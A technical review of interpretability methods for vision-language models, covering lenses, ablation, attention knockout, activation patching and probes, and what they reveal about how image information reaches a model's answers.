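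Results for the six existing models were more mixed. Molmo-7B-D reached 86% and Molmo-72B 78%, while LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B were between 55 and 62%. Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B scored only 33 to 35%. These six average roughly 58%, so the 68% figure is partly due to the models built for the study. Size alone doesn't explain the two weak results, since the much larger Molmo-72B did well, and the researchers leave the cause open.

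GPT-5 also labelled each related word by what it described. About 65 to 75% of the words described something visible in the patch or right beside it, and 11 to 16% described something elsewhere in the picture. If content generally left its patch as it went through the language model, the share describing things elsewhere should grow, but both shares hardly changed from layer to layer. This is fair evidence against a large loss of locality in these models. However, the detailed breakdown covers only the nine models built for the study and Qwen2-VL-7B, not the Qwen2.5-VL-7B in which Esmaeilkhani and Latecki saw poor maps.

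### Early visual tokens resemble text from the middle layers

Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens at the input usually match text states from much later layers rather than the first ones. With OLMo and the SigLIP image encoder, most of the closest matches for input visual tokens came from layer 8. With Qwen2 and SigLIP, the closest matches came from layer 16 regardless of the visual token's own layer. All six existing models showed a similar jump, although in Qwen2-VL-7B it was only to layer 4.

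Their explanation is that a language model's early layers adapt each word's embedding, which starts out the same in every sentence, to its context, while the encoder has already mixed information from the rest of the picture into each patch. In the models they built, the cosine similarity between a text token's hidden state and its input embedding often fell below 0.4 by layer 4, while for visual tokens it often stayed above 0.8 until the middle layers.

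Part of that stability may have a simpler cause, which is that the vectors for visual states in these models were often 10 to 100 times longer than those for text states, so adding a layer's output would barely change their direction. The language models were also frozen, so they never learned to process pictures. In Qwen2-VL-7B, whose language model was trained on images, the similarity of a visual token to its own input fell from 0.96 to 0.10 over the layers.

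In either case, the jump helps explain why the input-embedding lens often fails at the input. Visual tokens there resemble words in context, but the lens compares them with words that have no context yet.

### Does the caption collection or the judge inflate the score?

A set of millions of captions might contain a word that fits almost any patch. Krojer and colleagues tested this possibility on three models by randomly discarding most of the stored states.

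| Share of stored states kept | Visual tokens with a related word |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 58.4% |
| 1% | 67.3% |
| 10% | 72.5% |
| 100% | 71.6% |

So the size of the collection matters little, but its subject may matter more, because every caption describes part of a photograph. The stored states cover 26,862 vocabulary items, all from these captions, whereas the older lenses use the full vocabulary. For Llama 3 and Qwen2, that is more than 100,000 items, including pieces of code and words in many languages. A fairer comparison would restrict all three lenses to the same 26,862 items. This would probably help the logit lens, though it is hard to say how much.

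GPT-5, the judge, is lenient by design. It saw the patch together with its eight neighbours, and needed only one related word among the five to pass a token. Its instructions allowed it to accept colours, moods and activities, and anything related to "the whole image context". On 1,020 cases from all three lenses, its verdicts matched the researchers' own 84.4% of the time, against about 51% expected by chance. That gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.68 (agreement beyond chance, as a share of the maximum possible). This shows that GPT-5 applies the standard much as the researchers do, but not that the standard is strict enough.

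Two side experiments by Krojer and colleagues help show how easily a token can pass. After only 100 steps of training the projector, 11.7% of visual tokens passed, compared with 71.3% at the end, so a large collection and a lenient judge don't produce a high score by themselves. However, when they trained a model only to answer whether an object was at the top or the bottom of a picture, about 38% of its visual tokens still passed, on a few generic words such as "upper", "background" and "outside". "Upper" may well be accurate for a patch near the top, but "background" fits some part of almost any photograph.

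For these reasons, 68% is a weak estimate of the share of visual tokens that have a readable meaning. The advantage over the logit lens is better supported, because the same judge scored both methods and the gap is large.

The score also doesn't measure whether the model uses what LatentLens finds, which Krojer and colleagues consider a crucial limitation. One result hints that visual tokens can be readable without the model making use of what they hold. Models with the DINOv2 encoder, which learned from images without any text, had visual tokens about as readable as those of the other models, but their captions averaged 4.4 out of 10 for quality, compared with 6.8 for models with the other two encoders.

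### Correcting the state before decoding it

Another approach keeps the unembedding matrix but first transforms the state so it is closer to the last-layer states the matrix normally decodes. The tuned lens, introduced for text models in 2023, learns a correction for each layer. It replaces the state h with h + Wh + b, fitting the matrix W and the vector b so that the decoded probabilities match the model's final output probabilities at the same position.

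Krojer and colleagues fitted such corrections for four of their models: the three on which the logit lens did worst and the one on which it did best. They used about 1.15 million visual tokens from 2,000 pictures.

| Language model and encoder | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with SigLIP | 7.1% | 8.9% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3 with DINOv2 | 7.2% | 6.4% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2 with SigLIP | 10.8% | 7.4% | 74.3% |
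| OLMo with CLIP | 34.3% | 25.2% | 72.3% |

A likely reason the tuned lens fails is that it is fitted to reproduce the model's final probabilities at image positions, which nobody trained to mean anything. Even a perfect fit may therefore return nonsense. This doesn't fully explain the results with OLMo and CLIP, where the tuned lens helped in early layers but fell 31 to 44 percentage points below the logit lens in late ones, which should have needed little correction.

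The Jacobian lens doesn't try to match the output at one position. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it describes how a small change to the state at position t after layer l changes the final state at position t or any later position t′. The lens uses the average:

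J(l) = average over prompts, t and t′ of [ ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_l(t) ]

word probabilities = softmax( W_U · norm( J(l) · h ) )

The researchers computed the average from 1,000 prompts, which required gradients from backward passes through the model. Decoding a state then takes only a matrix multiplication before the usual steps, so anyone with a published set of matrices can do it without computing gradients. The logit lens is the special case in which J(l) leaves the state unchanged.

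In the toy vocabulary, the logit lens decodes a state of (0, 2) to "the". If the later layers on average swap the two numbers, J(l) turns the state into (2, 0), which decodes to "dog". Visual tokens affect the answer only through later positions, so including those positions matters. In an editing experiment that supports this, Zahedi and colleagues used directions from the Jacobian lens to replace one country with another at its own position, and the model gave the new country's capital in 73% of cases.

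The method has weaknesses too. In text, Gurnee and colleagues found its readings noisy in roughly the first third of the layers. It still returns single vocabulary items, so words split into several tokens remain ambiguous, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. It also relies on an average Jacobian, which, as *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out, need not behave like any of the Jacobians that went into it. This may be why Zahedi and colleagues found that country names ranked first or second at their own positions from layer 1, while words from their antonym and translation tests, such as "flat", ranked only around 200th at layer 4. Words with more meanings tended to rank worse.

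### The Jacobian lens on images

Gurnee and colleagues included only one picture among their main examples, a face, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to recognise as one. Others have since applied the Jacobian lens to visual tokens more directly. A LessWrong post, *reading into vlm hallucinations using the jacobian lens*, used it on LLaVA-1.5-7B and suggests that the model's states encode an object's absence even when its output describes the object as present.

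Huang and Wang adapted the fitting to images. An image can contribute far more tokens than a question, so they gave each type of token (image, text and formatting) equal weight in the average. They counted only effects on text positions, and also computed Jacobians from the image encoder's layers to the language model's final states, which lets the lens decode a patch before it reaches the language model. Even so, object names came near the top of the visual readings only after Huang and Wang subtracted an average image.

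Lee and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of the Jacobian lens with the logit lens, on GLM-5.2. They checked which of two words scored higher at each patch, a much easier test than ranking a whole vocabulary. On pictures of a dog on grass, "dog" scored higher on the dog's patches only from the middle layers under the logit lens, but from layer 12 of 78 under the Jacobian lens, while the grass still decoded to "grass". A lens biased towards "dog" would also do well on the dog's patches, so they added a control with six pictures of dogs and six of cats. The Jacobian lens distinguished dogs from cats starting at the first layer. The logit lens was unreliable until about layer 50, and up to about layer 45 it gave "dog" the higher score on the cats.

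This result and LatentLens suggest that the projector's output already represents recognisable objects, but that the logit lens can read them only after many layers of processing. However, Lee and colleagues could not repeat the Jacobian lens result on three smaller models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, that they had fitted with the same encoder. In those models, the Jacobian lens separated dogs from cats only weakly, and the logit lens did better in the late layers.

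Another experiment tested whether the directions affect answers. On GLM-5.2, adding the Jacobian direction for "cat" to the image tokens over a dog raised the score of "cat" above that of "dog" in at least 22 of 24 trials, and the model's written answers changed to match. The model still reported the dog's colour correctly in 11 of 12 trials. Random directions and the unembedding row for "cat" changed at most one answer in 24. On the smaller models, the Jacobian directions changed at most one answer in 12, although these models had named the animals correctly before the edit. The four models differ in family and training as well as size, so the experiment does not show which of these differences makes the lens work.

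## How is the route from image to answer traced with forward passes alone?

The logit lens can give sensible words for visual tokens even after the last layer, when the model no longer uses them. A readable state may therefore play no part in the answer. To trace what does affect the answer, researchers change something inside the model, run it forward again and compare the answers.

### What each intervention replaces

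Ablation can replace a vector with zeros (zero ablation) or with an average over many inputs (mean ablation). The later layers learned to process vectors in a certain range, and zero may lie outside it. Suppose one number in a state is 6 when a kettle is present and 4 when it is absent. Replacing it with 0 gives the model a value that never normally occurs, which could affect the answer in unpredictable ways. Replacing it with 5, the average of the two, removes the information about the kettle but keeps the number in its usual range.

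A token set to zero can still take up attention, unlike a missing token. In LLaVA-1.5's first layer, its key and value are both zero. The zero key makes its attention score 0 before the softmax, which still gives it a positive weight, and a large one if the other tokens have negative scores. Because its value is zero, the attention it receives adds nothing to the head's output.

Neo and colleagues chose mean ablation to keep the replacement in the normal range, because visual tokens usually have much longer vectors than text tokens. Averaging preserves this length only partly, since vectors that point in different directions partly cancel out. For example, (3, 4) and (3, −4) both have length 5, but their average, (3, 0), has length 3.

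Attention knockout blocks the connection between two sets of positions without changing the vectors. The researcher sets the mask entry M(s, t) to minus infinity for every position s that should stop receiving information and every position t that supplies it. As *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) describes, this applies in every head, and the softmax rescales the remaining weights to sum to one. If a head gives weights of 0.5 to the kettle, 0.3 to the stove and 0.2 to the floor, blocking the kettle changes them to 0, 0.6 and 0.4. Researchers usually block several consecutive layers, because the information could otherwise cross in the layer before or after.

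Patching replaces states with states from another input. For example, a researcher runs the model on a red kettle and on a blue one with the same question, then inserts some states from the blue run into the red run at one layer. If the answer changes to "blue", those states carried the colour in a form that the rest of the model could use. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, measure the effect as

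restoration score = (P_patched − P_first) / (P_second − P_first)

where each P is the probability of the second picture's answer. If "blue" has a probability of 0.02 in the red run, 0.92 in the blue run and 0.74 after patching, the score is 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.8.

### Removing the patches that show an object

Neo and colleagues used mean ablation to find out which visual tokens LLaVA-1.5 needs to identify an object. They chose COCO photographs with fewer than four annotated objects, in which the target object appeared once and covered about 2 to 4% of the picture. A model can guess an object from its surroundings, such as a computer mouse from the keyboard beside it. To exclude such cases, they covered the target object with noise and kept only the 4,318 images in which the model identified it before but not afterwards.

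They then replaced selected visual tokens, before these entered the language model, with the average visual token from 50,000 ImageNet pictures. They tested the model in three ways:

- They asked it to describe the image, and checked whether the description still contained the object's name.
- They asked "Is there a [object] in this image?"
- For 100 hand-picked images, they asked open questions such as "What is on the bed?" and started the model's reply with "It is a".

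The table gives the share of initially correct answers that became wrong. (The caption in the paper says that lower percentages mean a greater impact, but the definition in its text implies the opposite.)

| Tokens replaced | Average number | Descriptions | Yes/no questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33.3% | 15.4% | 33.3% |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 33.4 | 71.8% | 51.3% | 86.7% |
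| Object and two rings of neighbours | 60 | 76.9% | 64.1% | 92.2% |
| Tokens with unusually long vectors | 3.1 | 5.1% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Chosen by integrated gradients | 40 | 48.7% | 35.9% | 50.0% |
| Chosen by integrated gradients | 100 | 76.9% | 51.3% | 84.4% |
| Chosen at random | 40 | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Chosen at random | 250 | 24.4% | 0% | 16.7% |

Information about an object is mostly in the tokens at and around its location. Including the adjacent tokens more than doubled the effect on descriptions, probably because the image encoder had already spread some of the information to them. Tokens with unusually long vectors mattered little, though LLaVA could have relied on them to identify objects. Earlier work on image encoders had found that such tokens, usually in the background, seem to store information about the whole picture.

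The main percentages probably come from far fewer than 4,318 images. Every LLaVA-1.5 figure for descriptions and yes/no questions is a multiple of 1/39 or 1/41, which suggests about 40 images. If so, the comparison between 71.8% and 48.7% is between 28 images and 19. A second model, LLaVA-Phi, provides better evidence because its yes/no figures are consistent with 488 images. Replacing the object and adjacent tokens made 86.5% of those answers wrong, compared with 26.6% when replacing 40 tokens chosen by integrated gradients.

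### What is gained and lost without gradients

Neo and colleagues used integrated gradients to score tokens for the answer "Yes" to the yes/no question, then removed the tokens with the highest scores. The scoring took roughly 50 forward and 50 backward passes per image. Even on that question, they had to remove 100 tokens chosen by gradients to reduce LLaVA-1.5's performance as much as removing the 33.4 tokens at and around the object did.

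This doesn't show that forward passes are better at finding the important tokens, because the researchers already knew from COCO's outlines where to look. Testing the location took only one extra forward pass for a question with a one-token answer. Without outlines, a researcher would have to search:

- Replacing each of the 576 tokens in turn takes 576 passes, and may reveal little, because an object's patches hold overlapping information.
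- Sliding a block of 3 by 3 tokens across the grid takes 484 passes.
- Building up a set of 40 tokens, each time adding the one that does the most damage, takes 22,260 passes.

Integrated gradients takes little compute by comparison and needs no outlines, but it scores tokens individually. The 40 highest-scoring tokens may not be the 40 that do the most damage when removed together, an effect that ablation measures directly. Where gradients are available, a sensible compromise is to use them to suggest a set of tokens and then test that set with ablation.

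Researchers can also use attention weights from an ordinary run to choose which tokens to block. *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) ranked LLaVA-1.5-7B's visual tokens by the attention between them and the text, then blocked the flow of information from some of them to the text. Blocking the 10% with the most attention cut the score on TextVQA, a test of reading text in pictures, by more than half. Performance stayed stable with up to 90% of the tokens blocked, starting with those with the least attention.

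### Directly to the answer, or through the question

Information about an object still has to get from the visual tokens to the last position, where the model produces its answer. It could go there directly or pass through the question tokens first.

Neo and colleagues tested the direct route on their open questions by blocking attention from the last position to the object tokens and adjacent tokens. LLaVA-1.5 kept 82% of its performance when they blocked this attention in layers 15 to 24, and 67% when they blocked it in all layers. Blocking it in layers 1 to 10 had no effect. They conclude that the model extracts information about the object directly in the middle to late layers.

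The result is also evidence for an indirect route. On these questions, replacing the same tokens with an average had made 86.7% of the answers wrong, while blocking the direct connection in every layer reduced performance by only a third. In most cases, enough information still reached the last position through the question or other visual tokens.

In their work on cross-modal information flow, Zhang and colleagues found that information from the image reaches the answer mainly through the question. They studied four LLaVA models on six types of question from GQA, a collection of questions about photographs, and used only questions that the model answered correctly. They blocked routes in nine layers at a time and recorded the relative change in the probability of the answer, so a fall from 0.90 to 0.36 counts as −60%. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers.

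| Blocked connection | Where it mattered | Fall in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Image to question | Layers 0 to 4 | About 60% on average |
| Image to question | Around layer 10 | About 21% on average for four question types, less for the other two |
| Question to last position | Middle layers | Up to about 30%, depending on the question type |
| Image to last position | Hardly anywhere | Slight for one question type, negligible for the rest |

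They then blocked the patches showing the objects in the question separately from all other patches. Blocking the other patches caused most of the first fall, and blocking the object patches caused most of the second. They interpret this to mean that the question tokens first receive general information about the picture and then details of the relevant objects, before the result passes to the last position.

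*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) likewise found that blocking access to an object's tokens hurt LLaVA models in the early to middle layers but had little effect later. This is consistent with the later layers that Neo and colleagues identified, because the two experiments blocked different connections. The localisation study stopped all tokens after the image, including the question tokens, from attending to the object. The question tokens seem to collect information earlier than the last position does.

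### Descriptions without direct access to the picture

Kaduri and colleagues studied longer answers by having InternVL2-76B, which has 80 layers, describe 80 photographs. They used another language model to compare the objects in each description with those in the original description. They measured the match with the F1 score, which combines the share of original objects still mentioned with the share of mentioned objects that are correct. Even nearly identical descriptions scored only about 0.8, because the model judging them was inconsistent about what counts as an object.

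When the researchers stopped the generated tokens from attending to the image in every layer, the score was still 0.4. The descriptions named the main objects but often lost details such as a smartphone or a tube of toothpaste. The generated tokens could get visual information only from the tokens of the request to describe the image, so those tokens must have stored some of it. When the generated tokens could attend to the image only in layers 20 to 40, the score was close to the maximum of 0.8, so the middle layers seem to be enough to retrieve most of the details.

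When the researchers instead stopped the request tokens from attending to the image, the score fell to zero, even though the generated tokens could still attend to the image directly. Kaduri and colleagues take this as confirmation that the request tokens hold a compressed representation of the image. However, the examples they show are refusals, such as "I don't have the ability to describe images", or "I'm sorry" repeated over and over. The request tokens may have lacked even the information that an image was present. In that case, the zero score is little evidence of how much detail they normally hold.

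A more practical test better shows how much image information the request tokens hold. The researchers had the model process an image once with a request to describe it, then asked yes/no questions using only part of the stored states. The model averaged 84.8% with full access to the image and 61.0% with the request tokens alone, where guessing would give about 50%. Adding the 5% of image tokens that received the most attention raised the average to 81.5%. The request tokens therefore seem to hold a rough summary of the image, while the details remain in a small share of the image tokens.

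### Patching with pairs of pictures

After a knockout, the model may reach the same answer through another connection. Patching can help because it leaves all the connections in place, but the result depends on the second input.

Earlier work on BLIP, an older vision-language model, corrupted the input by adding random noise to the image's vectors. In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) argue that this gives misleading results because the noise pushes the model's internal states outside their normal range. Their method, NOTICE, uses pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. They ran the model on the goat picture, inserted states from the puppy run, and measured how much the probability of "puppy" rose.

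In BLIP, using noise identified only the last feed-forward layer as important, whereas using the picture pairs identified the middle layers. Pairs made with an image generator gave similar results to pairs of photographs, which suggests that incidental differences, such as the background, had little effect. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the important position was the correct answer word in the question in earlier layers and "Assistant:" at the end of the prompt in later ones, which fits a route from the image through the question to the answer.

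Patching every position in every layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, with a prompt of 640 tokens, would take 20,480 forward passes for one pair of pictures. Salazar and colleagues reduced this number by patching whole groups of tokens at once. They gave Qwen3-VL-4B one picture and replaced the states of the question tokens in all layers with those from a run on a second picture, for which the right answer was different. The visual tokens and the question tokens then supported different answers, and the table shows how often the model followed the question tokens.

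| Task | Drawn shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 0% | 3.3% |
| Saying where one object is relative to another | 98.0% | 91.4% |
| Saying where an object is in the picture | 0% | 89.9% |

So the model normally names objects by the direct route and compares positions through the question. The route for locating an object depends on the kind of picture, perhaps because a photograph contains other objects and the model has to find the right one first. The 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions gave similar results.

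The wording of the task can matter too. When the prompt listed the possible answers, the question tokens began to influence how the model named objects, but paraphrasing the question did not have this effect. The effect of listing answers may explain much of the disagreement between the two earlier studies. Three of the six question types that Zhang and colleagues used offer a choice, as in "wood or metal?", and two others involve comparing or combining objects. Neo and colleagues asked the model to name one object with no options, and Salazar and colleagues found the direct route when they reused those questions.

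### A route that the model can use but normally doesn't

Salazar and colleagues also gave Qwen3-VL-4B a picture of pure noise and inserted the question tokens' states from a run with the real picture. The model then correctly named every drawn shape and 81.9% of the objects in photographs. The question tokens therefore contain the object's identity, although the model does not use it when the visual tokens provide a different one. A probe on the question tokens would probably find the object, but could easily mislead researchers about how the model normally names it.

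Knockout alone would have been misleading here as well. Blocking the direct route in every layer did not reduce accuracy at naming objects, even though patching shows that the model normally uses that route. The model apparently relied on the question tokens instead. Salazar and colleagues therefore recommend patching with pairs of pictures to find the route in use, and knockout to test whether the model can do without it.

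This backup doesn't work equally well in both directions in every model. Stopping the question tokens from attending to the image did not affect how well Qwen3-VL-4B and InternVL3.5-4B named drawn shapes. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, it reduced accuracy from 100% to 24.5%, the same as with a black image, even though patching had suggested that LLaVA also names shapes by the direct route. As with InternVL2-76B's refusals, LLaVA may need question tokens that have attended to the image before it can use the visual tokens properly. At least some of the differences between studies therefore come from the models rather than the tasks.

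### Do the last visual tokens summarise the picture?

Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024) proposed a more specific route in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*. They asked LLaVA factual questions about pictures, such as which city a building is in. Restoring single layers could not undo the damage from adding noise to all 576 visual tokens, so they instead changed the question to make the picture irrelevant, for example by replacing "this building" with "Taj Mahal". They then restored states from the original run. The states that brought back the original answer were mainly in the first four layers.

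To trace the image information, Basu and colleagues computed how much each visual token contributed, through attention, to the words that refer to the picture. The largest contributions came from roughly the last 36 visual tokens, in the first layer. They suggest that these tokens may summarise the relevant information, but did not test this hypothesis by intervening.

Neo and colleagues tested a version of this by preventing the last row of 24 visual tokens from attending to any of the other visual tokens, so that the row could not collect a summary inside the language model. LLaVA-1.5's performance on the open questions did not change, whichever layers they blocked this attention in.

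This is good evidence that identifying an object doesn't depend on a summary formed in that row by the language model. It doesn't rule out what Basu and colleagues observed, because factual questions may use a different route, and because the contributions they measured were in the first layer, where the question tokens receive the projector's output before the language model has moved anything between visual tokens. Any summary at that point must have come from the image encoder, which the knockout left intact. Replacing the last 36 tokens with an average would test this directly. Those tokens may also contribute more just because they are closest to the question.

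### Models trained on images and text from the start

All the models so far were built by adding image input to an existing language model. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) compares such models with Chameleon and Emu3, which were trained on both images and text from the start and can generate both. In Chameleon and Emu3, much of the visual information passes through a single token, the marker that ends the image. Since this marker comes after the image, it can attend to every visual token.

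The researchers stopped the text from attending either to this marker or to all the image tokens before it. VQAv2 measures how well a model answers questions about pictures, and the COCO score measures the quality of its captions.

| Model | Test | No block | End marker blocked | Image tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | VQAv2 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Chameleon-7B | COCO | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
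| Emu3 | VQAv2 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Emu3 | COCO | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | VQAv2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | COCO | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

Chameleon did worse without the marker token than without all the image tokens. Emu3 depended on the marker less, and on VQAv2 it did worse without the image tokens. LLaVA-OneVision did not depend on the marker at all. Its score of 0.00 on VQAv2 is suspiciously low, because many of the questions have yes/no answers and guessing would get some right. The block may have stopped it from answering normally, as happened with InternVL2-76B.

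Serra and colleagues found the same contrast with patching. When they replaced the marker's state with one from a picture of a different animal, the new animal became more probable than the original in about 90% of cases for Chameleon and 75% for Emu3. The replacement had no measurable effect in LLaVA-OneVision.

The ability to generate images doesn't by itself explain the difference. Janus and VILA-U can also generate images, but they were built on existing language models, and they pass the information through many image tokens. Chameleon and Emu3 were instead trained on both images and text from the start, and their image tokens encode low-level visual detail rather than features already aligned with text. With only two such models, the study can't separate these two possible causes. The architecture doesn't make the bottleneck inevitable, because a model fine-tuned with the marker blocked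 learned to pass the information through other tokens, and its scores with the block came close to its normal ones.

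## When a model answers wrongly, was the visual evidence missing or unused?

Suppose a photograph shows a red traffic light and a vision-language model answers that it is green. The visual tokens may have contained no information that distinguished red from green, or they may have represented the red and the model answered "green" anyway. *Encoded but Unused*, which gives this example, calls the first a visual-representation failure and the second a visual-utilisation failure. A better image encoder would help with the first, while the second calls for changes in how the language model finds and uses the information the encoder supplies.

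To tell them apart, researchers have to check whether the visual states hold the evidence, and most do so with a trained probe.

### What a trained probe can establish

A linear probe for "red" computes

probability of red = σ( w · h + b )

where h is a stored hidden state and σ is the function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The researcher collects states for objects that people have labelled as red or not red, fits w and b on some of them, and measures accuracy on the rest.

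A probe can succeed without detecting red. If most of the red objects in the training pictures are fire engines, for example, it may learn to detect fire engines. It may also memorise its training examples. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, asks whether an accuracy of 87.8 is high or low, and notes that probes extract a good deal of information even from networks with random weights. As a check, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed training the same probe on randomly assigned labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on real labels minus its accuracy on random ones. Linear probes tend to be more selective than nonlinear ones, which can memorise more.

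Comparing a probe with one trained on random labels can reverse a conclusion. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), nonlinear probes on six text models seemed to decode the colours of objects, with the right colour among their top ten guesses at least 82% of the time. For one Llama model, the probe scored 82.4%, but a probe trained on random labels scored 88.2%. There were only about eight colours, so a probe could do well just by learning which words were possible answers.

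The check can mislead when some answers are more common than others. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) applied it to probes that predict a vision-language model's multiple-choice answers. The right answer was A for 71 of the 191 questions, so always guessing A scores 37% on the real labels but only about 25% on labels drawn evenly from four letters. A probe could therefore reach a selectivity of 12 percentage points without using any information from the model. Selectivity exceeded 25 points for the probes at one position, which is convincing, but stayed below 10 for those at another.

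A failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), the failure shows only that a linear probe cannot decode the property at that layer and position. More powerful probes don't solve the problem, because a sufficiently powerful one can recover anything computable from the input. For example, a large enough network could detect red in the raw pixels, but this would reveal nothing about the vision-language model.

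### Using the logit lens to flag invented objects

Jiang and colleagues had LLaVA and InstructBLIP describe 5,000 COCO photographs. To separate objects that were in the picture from those the models had invented, they used a score called internal confidence instead of a probe trained on full hidden states. The score is the highest logit-lens probability of an object's name anywhere in the picture. Their baseline was the probability the model assigned to the word when generating it.

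Internal confidence improved mean average precision, a measure of how well a ranking puts real objects above invented ones, by 22.45% for LLaVA and 47.17% for InstructBLIP. It improved ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen real object scores higher than a randomly chosen invented one, by 44.68% for LLaVA and 50.10% for InstructBLIP. Guessing gives a ROC-AUC of 0.5 and the maximum is 1, so if these are relative improvements, the baseline was at most 0.69 for LLaVA and 0.67 for InstructBLIP. In that case, the gains are large partly because the baseline was poor.

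Jiang and colleagues then tried to remove objects by editing the visual states. They took the language model's state for the object's name as a direction t, and changed each visual state k for which k · t was positive:

k′ = k − α · (k · t / |t|²) · t

With α = 1, this removes exactly the part of k that points along t. For LLaVA they used α = 3.5, which subtracts 3.5 times that part. When they edited one object at a time, 86.0% of LLaVA's invented objects disappeared from its descriptions, but only 6.9% of the real ones did. They also tested the method without specifying which objects were invented, by removing every object with an internal confidence below 0.1. This reduced the number of invented objects in 500 descriptions from 583 to 444.

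So invented objects often seem to have a weak trace in the visual states, and the model's false word depends partly on that trace. This makes it harder to classify evidence as missing or unused, because the states covering a traffic light could contain evidence for both red and green. A test for only one colour would not show which evidence is stronger.

### Encoders that do better than the models built on them

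In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared vision-language models with their own image encoders. They paired each of four encoders with Vicuna, training only the projector, and chose six tasks that require no knowledge beyond the picture. In several of these, the model has to match a marked point in one picture to one of four points, labelled A to D, in another. To test the encoder directly, they chose the candidate point whose encoder vector had the highest cosine similarity to that of the marked point. Only the depth task needed a trained probe.

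These are the results for the model with a CLIP encoder.

| Task | Encoder read directly | Full model | Full model with a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching parts of similar objects | 38.4% | 29.7% | 29.8% |
| Matching points in two images of a scene | 53.2% | 18.1% | 24.5% |
| Matching parts with the same function | 29.5% | 17.1% | 14.9% |
| Judging which object is closer | 85.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% |
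| Matching art styles | 76.1% | 53.8% | 43.9% |
| Finding the odd object out | 50.3% | 32.8% | 30.7% |

On most tasks, the picture hardly helped the model. On the four tasks that allowed it, the researchers also applied the direct comparison to visual tokens inside the projector and the language model, and it generally kept working through the layers. Fine-tuning the language model raised accuracy more than fine-tuning the encoder or the projector on most tasks. The researchers conclude that the information reaches the language model, which then fails to use it.

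The comparison is somewhat unfair to the full model. The direct test receives the coordinates of the points, while the model has to find the labelled dots in the picture before it can compare them. Vicuna had also never trained on images in these models, so unsurprisingly it used them badly. But Fu and colleagues found the same kind of gap in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose developers had trained the encoder together with the rest of the model. However, a language model can also make up for a weak encoder. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues) reports this for three models with CLIP-based encoders, based on experiments that blocked self-attention.

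### How VELens looks for evidence behind a single error

*Encoded but Unused* introduces VELens (Visual Evidence Lens) to examine why a model got a particular question wrong, which average scores don't show. The paper tests it on LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using 6,074 photographs from Visual Attributes in the Wild, a collection in which annotators marked objects and listed their attributes. Each question asked for the colour, material or shape of one object and listed the possible answers, such as 11 colours.

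For the red traffic light, the method works as follows.

1. Run the model and take the visual tokens inside the annotated box around the light.
2. At each of these patches and each layer, rank the vocabulary with the logit lens. The patch's score is the share of competing colour words that rank below "red". If "green" ranks above "red" and the other nine colours rank below it, the score is 0.9. (The method also counts variants of each word, such as "Red".)
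3. Average the scores over the patches, which gives one number per layer.
4. Put the numbers for all L layers in a list, S₁ to S_L.
5. Fit a logistic regression, which computes σ( b + w₁S₁ + … + w_L S_L ), and count red as present if the result is above a threshold.

The score compares "red" only with other colours, so it can be high even if commas and articles rank far above "red". The regression is trained on colours that annotators listed as present or absent on an object. A second probe checks whether the model represents the object itself, and VELens reports evidence only if both probes are positive.

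For the second probe, the researchers got the best results by comparing the attention weights from the object's name in the question to patches inside and outside the box. Combined with the ranking method for attributes, this gave a ROC-AUC of 0.95 on LLaVA and 0.91 on Qwen. Using rankings for both probes gave 0.94 and 0.90.

The next table compares the methods on attributes alone. The linear probe receives the full hidden state, averaged over the object's patches.

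| Model and attribute | VELens | Linear probe | Internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, colour | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| LLaVA, material | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| LLaVA, shape | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Qwen, colour | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Qwen, material | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Qwen, shape | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.67 |

VELens has little or no advantage over the linear probe on Qwen. Its main practical benefit is that the regression receives one number per layer instead of thousands, so it is less able to memorise the training examples and works with a few dozen per class. But it depends on the unembedding matrix, so it can miss a colour that the states represent in another direction. Shape is probably hardest because no single patch of a table shows whether the whole table is round.

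These scores measure how well the probe recovers the annotators' labels. They can't directly show how often VELens is right about what a model's states contain, because nobody has labels for that.

### Bounds on the share of errors with unused evidence

VELens found evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. To allow for mistakes by the probe, the researchers derived bounds on the true share, which we can call u. They altered each picture in two ways that should leave the right answer unchanged. One obscures the object by adding noise inside its box, and the other highlights the object by blurring everything else. The theorem states that

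1 − n / n_obscured ≤ u ≤ d / d_highlighted

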